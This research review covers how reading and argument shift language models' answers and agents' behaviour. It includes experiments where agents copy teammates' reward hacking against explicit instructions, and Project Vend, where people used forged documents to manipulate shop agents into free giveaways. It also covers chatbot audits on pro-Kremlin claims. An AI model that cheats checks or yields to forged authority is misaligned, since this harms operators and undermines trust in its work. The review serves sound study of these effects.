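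After the removal, the models also responded less to credible sources, whether the source was right or wrong. The researchers measured this in log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the model gives to the answer the source names. Log-odds can show a shift even when the model's final choice stays the same. A reliable source's correct claim raised Llama's log-odds for the right answer by 6.14 before the removal and by 2.86 afterwards, a drop of 53%. The effect of a wrong claim fell by 40%, from 6.49 to 3.88, so Llama lost more of the useful influence than of the harmful influence. In Qwen, the effect of correct claims fell by 25% and that of wrong claims by 36%.

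Shapira and colleagues then repeated the selection using only examples in which models followed reliable sources. The new set shared 38.8% of its 1,000 weights with the original set in Llama and 30.2% in Qwen. A set chosen from a factual recall task shared about 1%. Two selections based on different examples of sycophancy overlapped by 84.7% in Llama and 69.9% in Qwen. The overlap between sycophancy and following reliable sources is thus slightly under half of what one would expect if both behaviours used the same weights.

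This is good evidence that the two behaviours share some mechanisms in small models answering factual questions. The result may not extend to the moral and political positions that Geng and colleagues tested. Removing the weights had no consistent effect on how much the models praised users' work or validated their views. After the removal, pressure from a user still reversed 28% of Llama's moral judgments about personal conflicts, down from 33%, and 52% of Qwen's, down from 54%.

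### Separate responses to sources and users

Kumar and Chopra (2026) argue in *Authority Bias in Language Models* that following a source and agreeing with a user are distinct behaviours. In all but one of the eight models they tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source" changed between 45% and 88% of correct answers. Most of the models followed the source more often than they followed a user who claimed to be an expert.

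The source's more confident wording may explain some of that gap. The note's claim was that the answer "is" X, while the user was only "pretty sure", and tone had an effect in Ni's experiment. In a later test, Kumar and Chopra attributed the same quoted claim to either a verified expert source or the user, and the gap remained in all three models tested, at 20 to 50 percentage points.

Their main evidence for a distinction comes from inside the models. They recorded the models' internal activations with and without each kind of claim. The average difference gives a direction v in the space of activations. To remove that direction from an activation h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along it, with v scaled to length 1:

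h′ = h − (h · v)v

They removed the source direction and the user direction separately and measured how often each model still followed wrong claims. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Model | Direction removed | Following the source | Agreeing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
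| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction mainly affected source-following, and removing the user direction mainly affected agreement with the user. The effects were less distinct in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did. A fourth model gave no usable result, because removing a control direction reduced source-following as much as removing the source direction did.

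These findings conflict with those of Shapira and colleagues less than they seem to. The source and user directions point almost the same way, with cosine similarities between 0.90 and 0.99. If two directions of length 1 have cosine similarity c, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other has length √(1 − c²), which is 0.44 at a similarity of 0.90 and 0.14 at 0.99. Kumar and Chopra suggest that a large shared component represents the fact that someone endorsed an answer, while a smaller one depends on who endorsed it. They have not isolated the shared component, but another of their results supports the idea. A direction they derived from source claims in trivia questions also made GPT-OSS more likely to give way to a user over several turns, raising the rate from 39% to 91%.

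Models most likely use the same general process to take up claims from reading and from argument, with further influences that depend on the speaker and the setting. Training a model to defer less to users could then leave it vulnerable to misleading documents or make it ignore good ones, depending on which part of the process the training changes.

### The cost of training models to resist

Ma and colleagues trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user objected. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. On a fact-checking dataset, this training cut the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B abandoned correct answers under pressure by 32.9 percentage points. It also made the model correct its wrong answers less often when given a reference note, lowering that rate by 53.7 points.

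The training examples help explain why. In each one, the model has given an answer, a message disputes it, and the preferred response keeps the answer. A model can learn to give the preferred response by discounting any later message that disagrees with it, without learning to tell an unsupported objection from evidence. If the model's responses to objections and to evidence also share weights, as the pruning experiment suggests, training that weakens one will tend to weaken the other.

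Greater firmness can have the same effect. Yao and colleagues separate how strongly a model holds an answer from how far a suggestion moves it. They call the model's initial lead for its answer over the suggested one the gap, and the amount of that lead which the suggestion removes the push:

gap = log(probability of own answer) − log(probability of suggested answer)

push = gap before the suggestion − gap after it

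The model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the initial gap. With a push of 2, a model that gives its own answer a probability of 0.5 and the suggested answer 0.3 will switch, because the gap is only about 0.5. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.05 has a gap of about 2.9, so the same push leaves its answer unchanged. Post-training multiplied the typical gap by between 2 and 20 in the models studied, so many became harder to switch with a claim in the prompt, even though they gave that claim no less weight. A larger gap also protects wrong answers, so a low shift rate can be a sign of resistance to correction instead of good judgment.

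The trade-off is common but not inevitable. The training by Ma and colleagues reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset. In nine of those 12, it also made the model less responsive to evidence in at least one of the two framings, though sometimes only slightly. On questions about obscure people and things, however, Llama-3.1-8B yielded 41.9 points less often and accepted corrections from reference notes 9.6 points more often. Training on both kinds of example reduced Llama's yielding on the fact-checking dataset by 26.4 points without making it accept fewer corrections. But in seven of the 16 combinations, this joint training did not improve both behaviours.

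Instructions can have the same side effect as training. Shapira and colleagues tried system messages that told models not to defer to the user but did not mention other sources. The models deferred less to the user, and they also followed credible sources less often. The two reductions were closely correlated, at 0.87 across the frontier models.

The instructions worked much better when users only said which answer they wanted than when they gave a rationale. One instruction told Llama to consider whether a user's claim was correct before agreeing. It cut the share of answers that changed from 57.7% to 4.3% when users only stated a preference. When they gave a rationale, the share fell only from 89.7% to 79.2%, even though the rationales were little more than assertions that the other options had been ruled out. Such an instruction may therefore offer little protection against a partisan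 document or a skilled debater, since both supply reasons.

In the experiments by Seo and colleagues, larger models abandoned fewer correct answers when the user was wrong, and in most model families they also accepted more corrections when the user was right. Resistance to wrong suggestions and openness to correction can therefore improve together, at least on factual questions. However, larger models were no better at recovering from their own mistakes when the user suggested another wrong answer.

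## Experiments on agents that act after being influenced

Agents search the web, write code and pass messages to one another, so a changed position matters more if it alters their work. Geng and colleagues looked for this in tasks where the action implied a political stance. Influence could also affect unrelated work, such as writing a Python function after a conversation about university tenure.

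### A conversation about opinions before an unrelated task

The researchers behind *Persuasion Propagation* tested for this spillover, which gives the paper its name. Each persuasive run had five steps:

1. The agent chose between two opposed statements on one of five topics, such as whether to reform university tenure or limit the risks to the first Mars colonists.
2. A language model wrote one sentence, of at most 28 words, against the agent's choice. It used one of five tactics: logic, authority, evidence, urgency or anchoring, which makes a request seem modest by first mentioning a more demanding one.
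3. Three follow-up steps pressed the agent to commit itself.
4. The agent stated its position again, had eight exchanges on unrelated subjects, and stated its position a third time.
5. The agent received a coding or web research task. The research prompt told it to visit at least five websites and summarize what it found.

One comparison group had no such conversation before the task. Another received a neutral text of similar length instead of the persuasive sentence, then also went through commitment steps. The table shows the average results for web research by GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model.

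| Measure | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution time (seconds) | 83.1 | 61.5 | 95.9 |
| Searches | 2.51 | 2.47 | 3.13 |
| Different pages visited | 4.62 | 4.22 | 5.24 |
| Domains visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |

By the paper's main figures, execution took 56% longer after the persuasive conversation than after the neutral one (95.9 / 61.5 ≈ 1.56), and the agents visited 16.3% more domains (2.42 / 2.08 ≈ 1.16). Compared with having no conversation, execution took only 15% longer after persuasion, and the agents visited 2% fewer domains, a difference easily explained by chance.

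The two baselines give such different results because the neutral conversation itself shortened execution by 26% and reduced the number of domains by 16%. If something about the neutral text made agents cut their work short, that would look like an effect of persuasion in the comparison with the neutral group. Repeating the test with several neutral texts would help rule this out.

Execution time also depends on how fast websites and servers respond. The number of pages visited is less sensitive to such delays, so it is better evidence of how much the agents did. They visited 24% more pages than after the neutral conversation and 14% more than with no conversation.

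The extra activity did not improve their reports. A judging model rated the reports from 1 to 5. Compared with agents that had no conversation, overall quality was 0.20 points lower for agents that had changed their position and 0.10 lower for those that had resisted, but 0.13 higher after the neutral conversation. These differences are small. The judge received only the task and the report, so it could not check the claims against the pages the agents had visited.

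In the coding tasks, by contrast, persuaded agents finished faster and made larger revisions, so persuasion does not simply make agents work longer.

### Whether the new position explains the new behaviour

The agents often changed their position even without a persuasive tactic. The table shows the percentage that changed at the second question, including those that later changed back.

| Model | No named tactic | Range across the five tactics |
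|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 80.1 | 84.7–90.8 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 38.3 | 45.9–50.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2 | 65.8–80.6 |

Chance could explain the 38.3% for Mistral but not the other two figures in the first column, which are well above 50%. Something in the procedure must have moved GPT-4.1-nano and Llama. The commitment steps are the most likely cause, since the neutral condition also includes them. Running the experiment without them would show how much effect the persuasive sentence has by itself.

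These rates make it hard to attribute the change in behaviour to the change in position. With a persuasive tactic, the share of GPT-4.1-nano agents that changed position rose by only 5 to 11 percentage points, too small an increase to easily explain why execution took 56% longer. Agents given a persuasive sentence also behaved much the same whether or not it persuaded them. The 491 runs with persuaded agents averaged 94.8 seconds and 3.2 searches, and the 259 with unpersuaded agents averaged 97.9 seconds and 3.0 searches.

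The researchers also compared combinations of tactic and persona, a one-sentence description of the agent's style, such as "polite, structured, and efficient in reasoning". Combinations that made agents more susceptible to persuasion did not reliably produce larger changes in behaviour. The wording or tone of the conversation may affect later work directly, rather than through the agent's position, or the agent may agree without its new position affecting anything else. The researchers might also have missed a real relationship because the combinations differed so little in how well they persuaded agents. With a persuasive tactic, the share of GPT-4.1-nano agents whose change lasted through the unrelated exchanges ranged only from 61% to 75%.

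In another test, instead of persuading the agent, the researchers told it in the prompt that it believed or disbelieved a claim and should let this influence its judgment. Believers averaged 3.2 searches and disbelievers 4.4. Both groups had similar instructions, so the instruction to act on an attitude does not explain the gap. But the assigned belief reduced searching, whereas the persuasive conversation increased it, so a new belief does not seem to have one consistent effect on how an agent works.

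The design mixes reading and arguing, so the results cannot show which affects behaviour more. The persuasive sentence is written to suit the agent's stance but not adjusted after the agent replies, while the commitment steps add further turns. The researchers also used only five tasks of each kind and tested small models, not newer frontier models.

### Persuasion through a network

Agents that work in groups can pass influence on to one another. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) reports 4,400 simulations of small social networks, run with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers took the pattern of who follows whom from five real Twitter networks of 18 to 42 accounts. Each simulation lasted ten rounds and concerned one of 55 policy statements, such as "Voting should be mandatory in national elections".

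In half the simulations, one agent argued for the statement. In the other half, a second agent argued against it. The remaining agents read a feed of up to ten posts with their replies, and could then post, comment, repost, like or do nothing. After each round, the researchers measured each agent's stance from the probabilities it gave to seven answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree":

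b = Σ pₖ(k − 1)/6

Here pₖ is the probability of answer k, so b runs from 0 for certain strong disagreement to 1 for certain strong agreement.

With one persuader, 69% to 83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards the statement, depending on the model, compared with 22% to 52% in the densest network. With two persuaders, movement towards the statement was more common in the densest network (49% to 68%) than in the others (37% to 55%). The researchers conclude that dense connections weaken a lone persuader but strengthen the statement's supporter when there is also an opponent.

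The agents' starting positions may be a simpler explanation for the first result. The researchers gave agents closer to the persuader a more favourable initial stance, so nearly all agents in the densest network already agreed with the statement and had less room to move. The researchers acknowledge that their design links network position to initial stance. They also tested only one dense network.

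A smaller test gives better evidence that the persuaders' posts caused the movement. In 32 runs, the researchers kept the network fixed and compared the original opening statement with its negation. With two persuaders, GPT-4.1 agents moved up by 0.093 on average with the original statement and down by 0.141 with its negation. The direction of movement reversed in three of the four combinations of model and number of persuaders. The exception was GPT-4o with one persuader, which the researchers attribute to the model's strong initial preference.

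To study how influence travelled, the researchers logged every post each agent saw. They separated posts that came directly from a persuader and posts that came through another agent that had taken the persuader's side. They estimated the change in an agent's stance each round associated with seeing one more post of each kind. The table shows the range of these estimates across the four models when two persuaders competed.

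| Exposure | Associated change in stance |
|---|---|
| Supporter, direct | +0.0025 to +0.0055 |
| Opponent, direct | −0.0069 to −0.0037 |
| Supporter, relayed | −0.0003 to +0.0005 |
| Opponent, relayed | −0.0053 to −0.0004 |

An agent saw about 50 direct posts from each side over the ten rounds. Together, these posts correspond to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent. The opponent's relayed posts correspond to a shift of only 0.015 to 0.053.

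The researchers did not assign these exposures at random, so an agent that was already changing its stance might have followed different accounts and seen different posts. The direct associations remained when the analysis controlled for the agent, round, network, topic and previous stance. The association for the opponent's relayed posts lost statistical significance under some controls, so the evidence for influence through intermediaries is weaker.

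When there was only one persuader, the number of posts an agent saw had almost no association with how far its position shifted, even though most agents shifted. A few posts may have been enough, with later ones adding little. That would fit Naphade's finding that one or two documents were usually enough to change an answer.

Competition between persuaders had a clearer effect. A lone persuader generally pulled average stances away from those the model gave with no network or instructions, but with two persuaders the averages ended close to that default. Individual agents were less settled, however, and 57.8% of GPT-4o agents with two persuaders started neutral and then moved back and forth.

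Little of this movement appeared in the agents' messages, of which only 12.4% softened a stance and 0.18% reversed one. Agents that amplified a persuader's position had typically already moved towards it. This suggests that a changed stance can lead to action, but the simulation itself creates part of this link, because each agent's instructions describe its current stance.

### Copying what a teammate did

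Agents can also influence one another without arguing. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on reward hacking, which here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests required a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed that test. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code that targeted particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could cheat by writing code that returned the required wrong answer.

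In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code submissions, which were usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected". Agents rarely cheated when working alone, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat.

Seeing the cheat explains only part of the increase. When agents learned that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. The acceptance rule encouraged some cheating by itself, so 33% is a fairer baseline for a team than the rate among agents working alone.

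Observing a teammate differs from both reading a one-sided document and taking part in a debate. The agent reads a file, but the file contains only code and a label, with no argument for cheating, and nobody replies to the agent. The experiments also measured what agents did, not their position on cheating, so an agent might copy a cheat and still say that cheating is wrong. Copying may partly be in-context updating, since an accepted cheat is evidence about what the system rewards, although the instructions had explicitly forbidden cheating.

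Vaid isolated the effect of the label by planting the same cheating code in the record and changing only whether it was labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Nearly every agent copied the code when it was labeled "accepted", and most still copied it when it was labeled "rejected". Agents had some reason to doubt the "rejected" label, because the code passed the visible tests and the stated rule was that passing code would be accepted.

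When an AI reviewer made the decision instead, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a rejected cheat. That is far below 94% and close to the 33% who cheated before seeing any submission, so a credible rejection may cancel much of the effect of seeing the cheat, although Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. The two experiments used different acceptance procedures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

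Cheating also carried over to new tasks. Agents were given a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also empty. It is unknown whether an accepted cheat would have a lasting effect if it entered a shared memory or a model's training data.

To see how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Apart from the planted cheater, whether an agent had a cheating neighbour depended on chance and the agents' own choices. The experiments with planted records therefore give firmer evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

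Warnings from honest agents were the closest thing to argument in these experiments. They reduced cheating when they came before the system accepted the cheat, but mostly failed after that. Copying also fell when the record included an audit that had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. The agents seem to have responded more to how the system treated the cheat than to a teammate's objections.

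About 80% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid repeated the key conditions with other models, including Claude Opus 5.5, but most of the figures above describe Luna alone. Other models may copy a teammate's cheat more or less often.

### Recording what changed an agent's stance

What an agent says is a poor guide to what influenced it. The agents in the network simulations seldom mentioned that their stance had changed, and Naphade's models could rarely identify the document that had influenced them most. In *Belief Engine*, Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026) propose storing an agent's stance outside the language model, in a record researchers can inspect.

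After each message, the system extracts the arguments, notes which side each supports and scores its strength. If two arguments for the same side are nearly identical, only the stronger counts. A fixed rule then calculates a stance S between −1 (against) and +1 (for), and the language model writes a reply that expresses it. The calculation uses log-odds:

ℓ(S) = ln((1 + S)/(1 − S))

Arguments for the proposition raise ℓ, and arguments against it lower ℓ. If new arguments lower ℓ by 1, an agent at S = 0.75 goes from ℓ = ln 7 ≈ 1.95 to 0.95 and ends at S ≈ 0.44. An agent at S = 0.93 moves only to about 0.82. The same arguments therefore change an extreme stance less than a moderate one.

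Researchers can adjust uptake, which controls how strongly new evidence counts, and anchoring, which controls how much weight the agent's initial arguments keep. In debates on compulsory voting against a scripted opponent, GPT-4o-mini agents started at about +0.93. They ended at +0.81 with low uptake (0.2) and at −0.49 with maximum uptake (1.0).

Yang and colleagues also compared the Belief Engine with two systems that asked the model to reconsider its stance after each message, one of which also retrieved earlier arguments. In 150 debates, two agents started 1.5 points apart and exchanged messages for 15 rounds. They ended 0.53 points apart with the Belief Engine, 1.12 with reconsideration alone and 1.02 with reconsideration plus retrieval.

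A smaller gap does not mean that the agents reasoned better, since the researchers could widen or narrow it by changing the uptake setting. In a separate test, splitting each message into its arguments (about six on average) instead of storing it as one record also reduced the final gap, by 1.09 points, because the rule had more evidence to add up.

The Belief Engine has one clear advantage over the models that Naphade tested, which often changed their answers after reading paraphrases of a single document. Its stance did not move when the researchers repeated equivalent evidence three or five times. This was a controlled check, and paraphrases that differ more might still shift its stance.

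The extraction step identifies an argument's side more reliably than its strength. It identified the side correctly for 94 of 97 short arguments, but strength scores from a language model had almost no correlation with human ratings of quality (0.09). Scores from a classifier trained on similar data correlated much more strongly with those ratings (0.72).

As a model of people, the Belief Engine is only slightly better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. Yang and colleagues used it to reconstruct the final opinions of 2,495 participants in online discussions, on the same scale from −1 to +1. Its typical error was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for assuming no change. For people who had moved in the direction of the evidence, the error fell from 0.718 to 0.395. However, the researchers could identify those people only from their final opinions, so the system could not have predicted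 whom it would fit well.

The Belief Engine also cannot show how a language model would change its own stance, because the researchers' rule determines the change. Its record covers only changes that come through arguments. A teammate's accepted cheat contains no argument to extract, so an agent could copy it and the record might not show why. The experiments tested what the agents wrote in discussions, so we don't yet know whether an agent's searches or code would follow the recorded stance.

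## What deployed agents and chatbots have shown

How much reading and argument matter in practice depends on how often models encounter each, as well as on how strongly each affects them.

### What fills an agent's context

Most of what a working agent reads comes from its tools. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (Mason, 2026) analysed 857 sessions between one heavy user and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Tool results made up 79.4% of the conversation text, the model's own writing 12.7% and the user's 7.9%. Three quarters of the tool output came from reading files.

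Tool results also take up the largest share in other measurements, but the size of that share varies. In 55 runs on benchmark coding tasks, *Measure Before You Manage* (2026) attributes 55.5% of the content to tool outputs and another 28.3% to source code and similar files. Excluding the tenth of tasks with the lowest shares and the tenth with the highest, tool outputs made up between 23% and 78% of the content. In *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined real use of newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Tool results again took up the largest share and kept growing as the agents worked.

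Tool results also outnumber messages from people. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, collected about 4,300 sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex from 43 developers. The model responded to user messages an average of 8.9 times per session and to tool results 73.6 times. A few very long sessions raise these averages, and the medians are 1 and 15. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *TokTier*, found that one user message typically led to three to five calls to the model, but the top 1% of messages led to about 90 or more.

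A message labelled as the user's may come from software. According to *TraceDance* (2026), people wrote 74.8% of such messages in Claude Code but only 30.8% in OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. The software around the model generated the rest, including reminders and scheduled prompts. Agents also write to each other. Of Mason's 857 sessions, 567 were subtasks that one agent delegated to another.

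People seldom step in while an agent works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow or doing too much (17%). Few of these interruptions would resemble a debate. People may still be supervising, since 73% of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents appeared to involve a human in some way.

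None of these measurements shows how much one-sided text an agent reads. Nearly all the sessions involved programming, and source code and test results rarely contain arguments for a position. An agent researching rent control could read far more advocacy.

### An illustration with invented effect sizes

Suppose an agent has to settle one question during a session with Zhu and colleagues' average numbers, rounded to 74 tool results and 9 user messages. Suppose also that each tool result has a 1% chance of changing its answer, that each user message has a 5% chance, and that all these chances are independent. Both percentages are invented. The probability of at least one change is then:

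from reading: 1 − 0.99⁷⁴ ≈ 52%

from argument: 1 − 0.95⁹ ≈ 37%

A user message is five times as likely as a single tool result to change the model's answer here, but the model reads many more tool results. At the median counts of 15 tool results and 1 user message, the tool results have a 14% chance of changing the answer at least once, and the user message has a 5% chance.

Using measured shift rates in this calculation would be misleading because they describe the effect of a whole book or a ten-round debate, not of one file or message. For example, multiplying GPT-5's 13.5% shift after reading by 74 tool results would predict ten reversals on every question.

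The assumption of independence is also wrong. Most tool results have no bearing on the question, documents on opposite sides partly cancel each other out, and a second document on the same side usually adds less than the first. It is unclear what counts as one exposure, because a file stays in the context and the model processes it again at each step. In the median session where Mason's user worked with the agent directly, the model reprocessed the average byte of tool output 84 times.

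Users also have more influence than the number of their messages suggests, because they can tell an agent what to do without persuading it of anything, and can choose what it reads.

### The shops run by Claude

In Project Vend, people could argue with an agent that controlled money. In 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs had a Claude model, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack.

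In the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic found that customers talked Claudius into discount codes, lower prices and free items, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube. Claudius also responded to a sensible argument against discounts. One employee questioned the point of an employee discount when 99% of the customers were employees, and after more discussion Claudius announced that it would eliminate discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Claudius relied on notes because its full history was too long for its context, so the argument may have been missing from its context when the next customer asked for a discount. New requests may also have outweighed the argument.

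Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive. After Seymour arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic credits some of the shop's improvement to a procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before it answered. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so the fall in discounts doesn't show that the agents had become harder to persuade.

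Claudius still accepted claims without evidence. One employee convinced it that everyone in one part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Anthropic suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful. This fits Yao and colleagues' finding that post-training made models give way more often when a user objected.

Listening to customers also prevented a mistake. Both agents were ready to agree to a contract that fixed the price of onions months ahead, until an employee told them that US law bans such contracts. Seymour then cancelled the plan. An agent trained to ignore objections might have gone ahead with it.

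The Wall Street Journal tried both setups in its newsroom in late 2025, with nearly 70 journalists in the chat. Claudius, running on the older model, declared a giveaway meant to last a day after one reporter had exchanged more than 140 messages with it. A colleague then cited a company rule that did not exist, and Claudius cut every price to zero. The business was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

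The newer model, with Seymour in charge, at first refused price cuts. The reporter who had secured the giveaway then produced forged company documents purporting to show that the board had suspended Seymour's authority and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Seymour, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything became free again.

The forged documents served as evidence about who was in charge, not as arguments for free snacks. If they had been genuine, complying would have been reasonable. The agents' mistake was to accept them without adequate verification. The episode also combines reading with live argument, because a person supplied the documents while trying to persuade the agent. The users in Shapira and colleagues' experiments who cited a tool similarly relied on an outside source to make their claims more credible.

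Neither shop provides a success rate. The journalists could try as often as they liked, so even a tactic that rarely worked might have succeeded eventually, and a news story is more likely to include the successes. The causes are also uncertain. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its context filled up. Anthropic also said the model had fewer guardrails than the models it offers to the public. Giving the same forged documents to an agent with a nearly empty context would test the first explanation. The trials do show that people can argue an agent into costly actions outside a laboratory.

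The two agents also affected each other when neither was trying to persuade. Claudius and Seymour had a Slack channel for discussing business, but Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into messages about "eternal transcendence". Both agents ran on the same model, so they may have reinforced tendencies they shared. Anthropic eventually dealt with the problem by using firmer prompts.

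### Chatbots and the Pravda network

Evidence about reading outside the laboratory comes mainly from chatbots that search the web. Much of the debate concerns the Pravda network, a group of websites (about 150 in early 2025) that republished pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. The network produced an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had few human readers. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, argues in *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network's real audience is AI. The company tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, using three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumed the claim was true, and a "malign" prompt designed to produce misinformation.

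Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much less alarming result in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. They gave 13 prompts to four chatbots from two locations, four times each.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Published or tested | March 2025 | April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Different prompts | 45 | 13 |
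| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Answers that repeated or supported the false claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to Pravda sites | 12% | 8% |

The studies are much closer on how often chatbots linked to Pravda sites than on how often they endorsed false claims. Differences in scoring explain some of the gap in endorsements. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation even if it repeated the claim with a caveat, whereas Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. They also accuse NewsGuard of mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. Under its published method, NewsGuard puts answers that identify a claim as misinformation in a separate category, so this criticism seems to apply mainly to answers with milder caveats.

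The prompts differed as well. A third of NewsGuard's prompts, 150 in all, were malign, and some of these included instructions for getting around safeguards. The chatbots failed about 151 times in total, so the total alone can't show how often ordinary questions led to failures. Some did, according to NewsGuard's examples. When it asked why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, which he had not done, six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact. Alyukov and colleagues included three widely debunked claims among their 13 prompts, which probably lowered the rate they found.

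Gemini gave 14 of the 21 supporting answers in the Harvard study, so a different selection of chatbots could have changed the result considerably. The study's 416 answers came from only 13 prompts, each used 32 times, so they are less informative than answers to 416 different prompts would be.

The two groups also disagree about the cause. NewsGuard blames "grooming", in which propagandists flood the web so that AI systems absorb their claims. Alyukov and colleagues blame data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little. They reason that if grooming worked broadly, chatbots would cite Pravda sites on many kinds of question, but almost all of the 34 answers that cited the network came from narrow prompts about details missing from mainstream coverage. Only four of the 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

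The two explanations are compatible, because a network that publishes millions of articles will fill many data voids whether or not it aims at them. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids, but they doubt that Pravda does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material indiscriminately. Either way, a chatbot that searches a neglected topic may find documents supporting only one side, and the models Naphade tested were easiest to sway in that condition.

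Neither audit shows that reading a Pravda page caused a false answer. At least 95 of NewsGuard's 151 failures contained no link to a false Pravda story, and the network copies its material from other outlets that a chatbot might have found instead. Chatbots could also have learned the claims in training, since developers train models on Wikipedia and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources. Researchers could separate these routes by asking each question with search off, with search on, and with search on but the Pravda pages removed from the results. The test with search off would also show whether the chatbot had any earlier position to shift, which is doubtful for an invented event from the previous month.

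Results also change quickly. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports that chatbots failed to counter the network's claims 24% of the time, counting non-answers as failures. The March figure, counted the same way, was 52%. The improvement could reflect better chatbots, easier claims or both.

A year later, Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez (2026), in *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem*, reported that the free version of Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 3 of 20 answers to ordinary prompts, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, Claude had cited such sources in 4% of answers to similar prompts. The authors call this a sharp increase, but if the true rate were still 4%, about one audit in 20 would produce three or more such answers by chance. That probability is likely higher in practice, because the 20 prompts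 covered only ten claims, and Claude tends to repeat a claim in one answer if it repeats it in another.

One of those failures resembles the episode with the forged board documents. Claude repeated a false claim about what the French magazine Le Point had reported and cited a Pravda site as its source, apparently without checking the magazine's own website.

### What developers tell their models to do

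Like OpenAI's Model Spec, the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 gives no authority to instructions in documents and tool results. Anthropic also asks Claude to judge how reliable such material is, for example by trusting an established programming tool more than a low-quality website.

Both companies' rules leave room for users to change a model's mind. The Model Spec tells models not to change their stance solely to agree with a user, but they can still change it for a good reason. Anthropic's constitution requires complete firmness only on a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. Claude may grant that a compelling argument to break one is interesting, but should still refuse. Decisions outside that list, such as what to charge for a snack, are left to Claude's judgment.

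The rule about authority covers only commands, so it offers little protection against forged board minutes or a Pravda article. A model can correctly treat such a document as information and still misjudge whether it is true.
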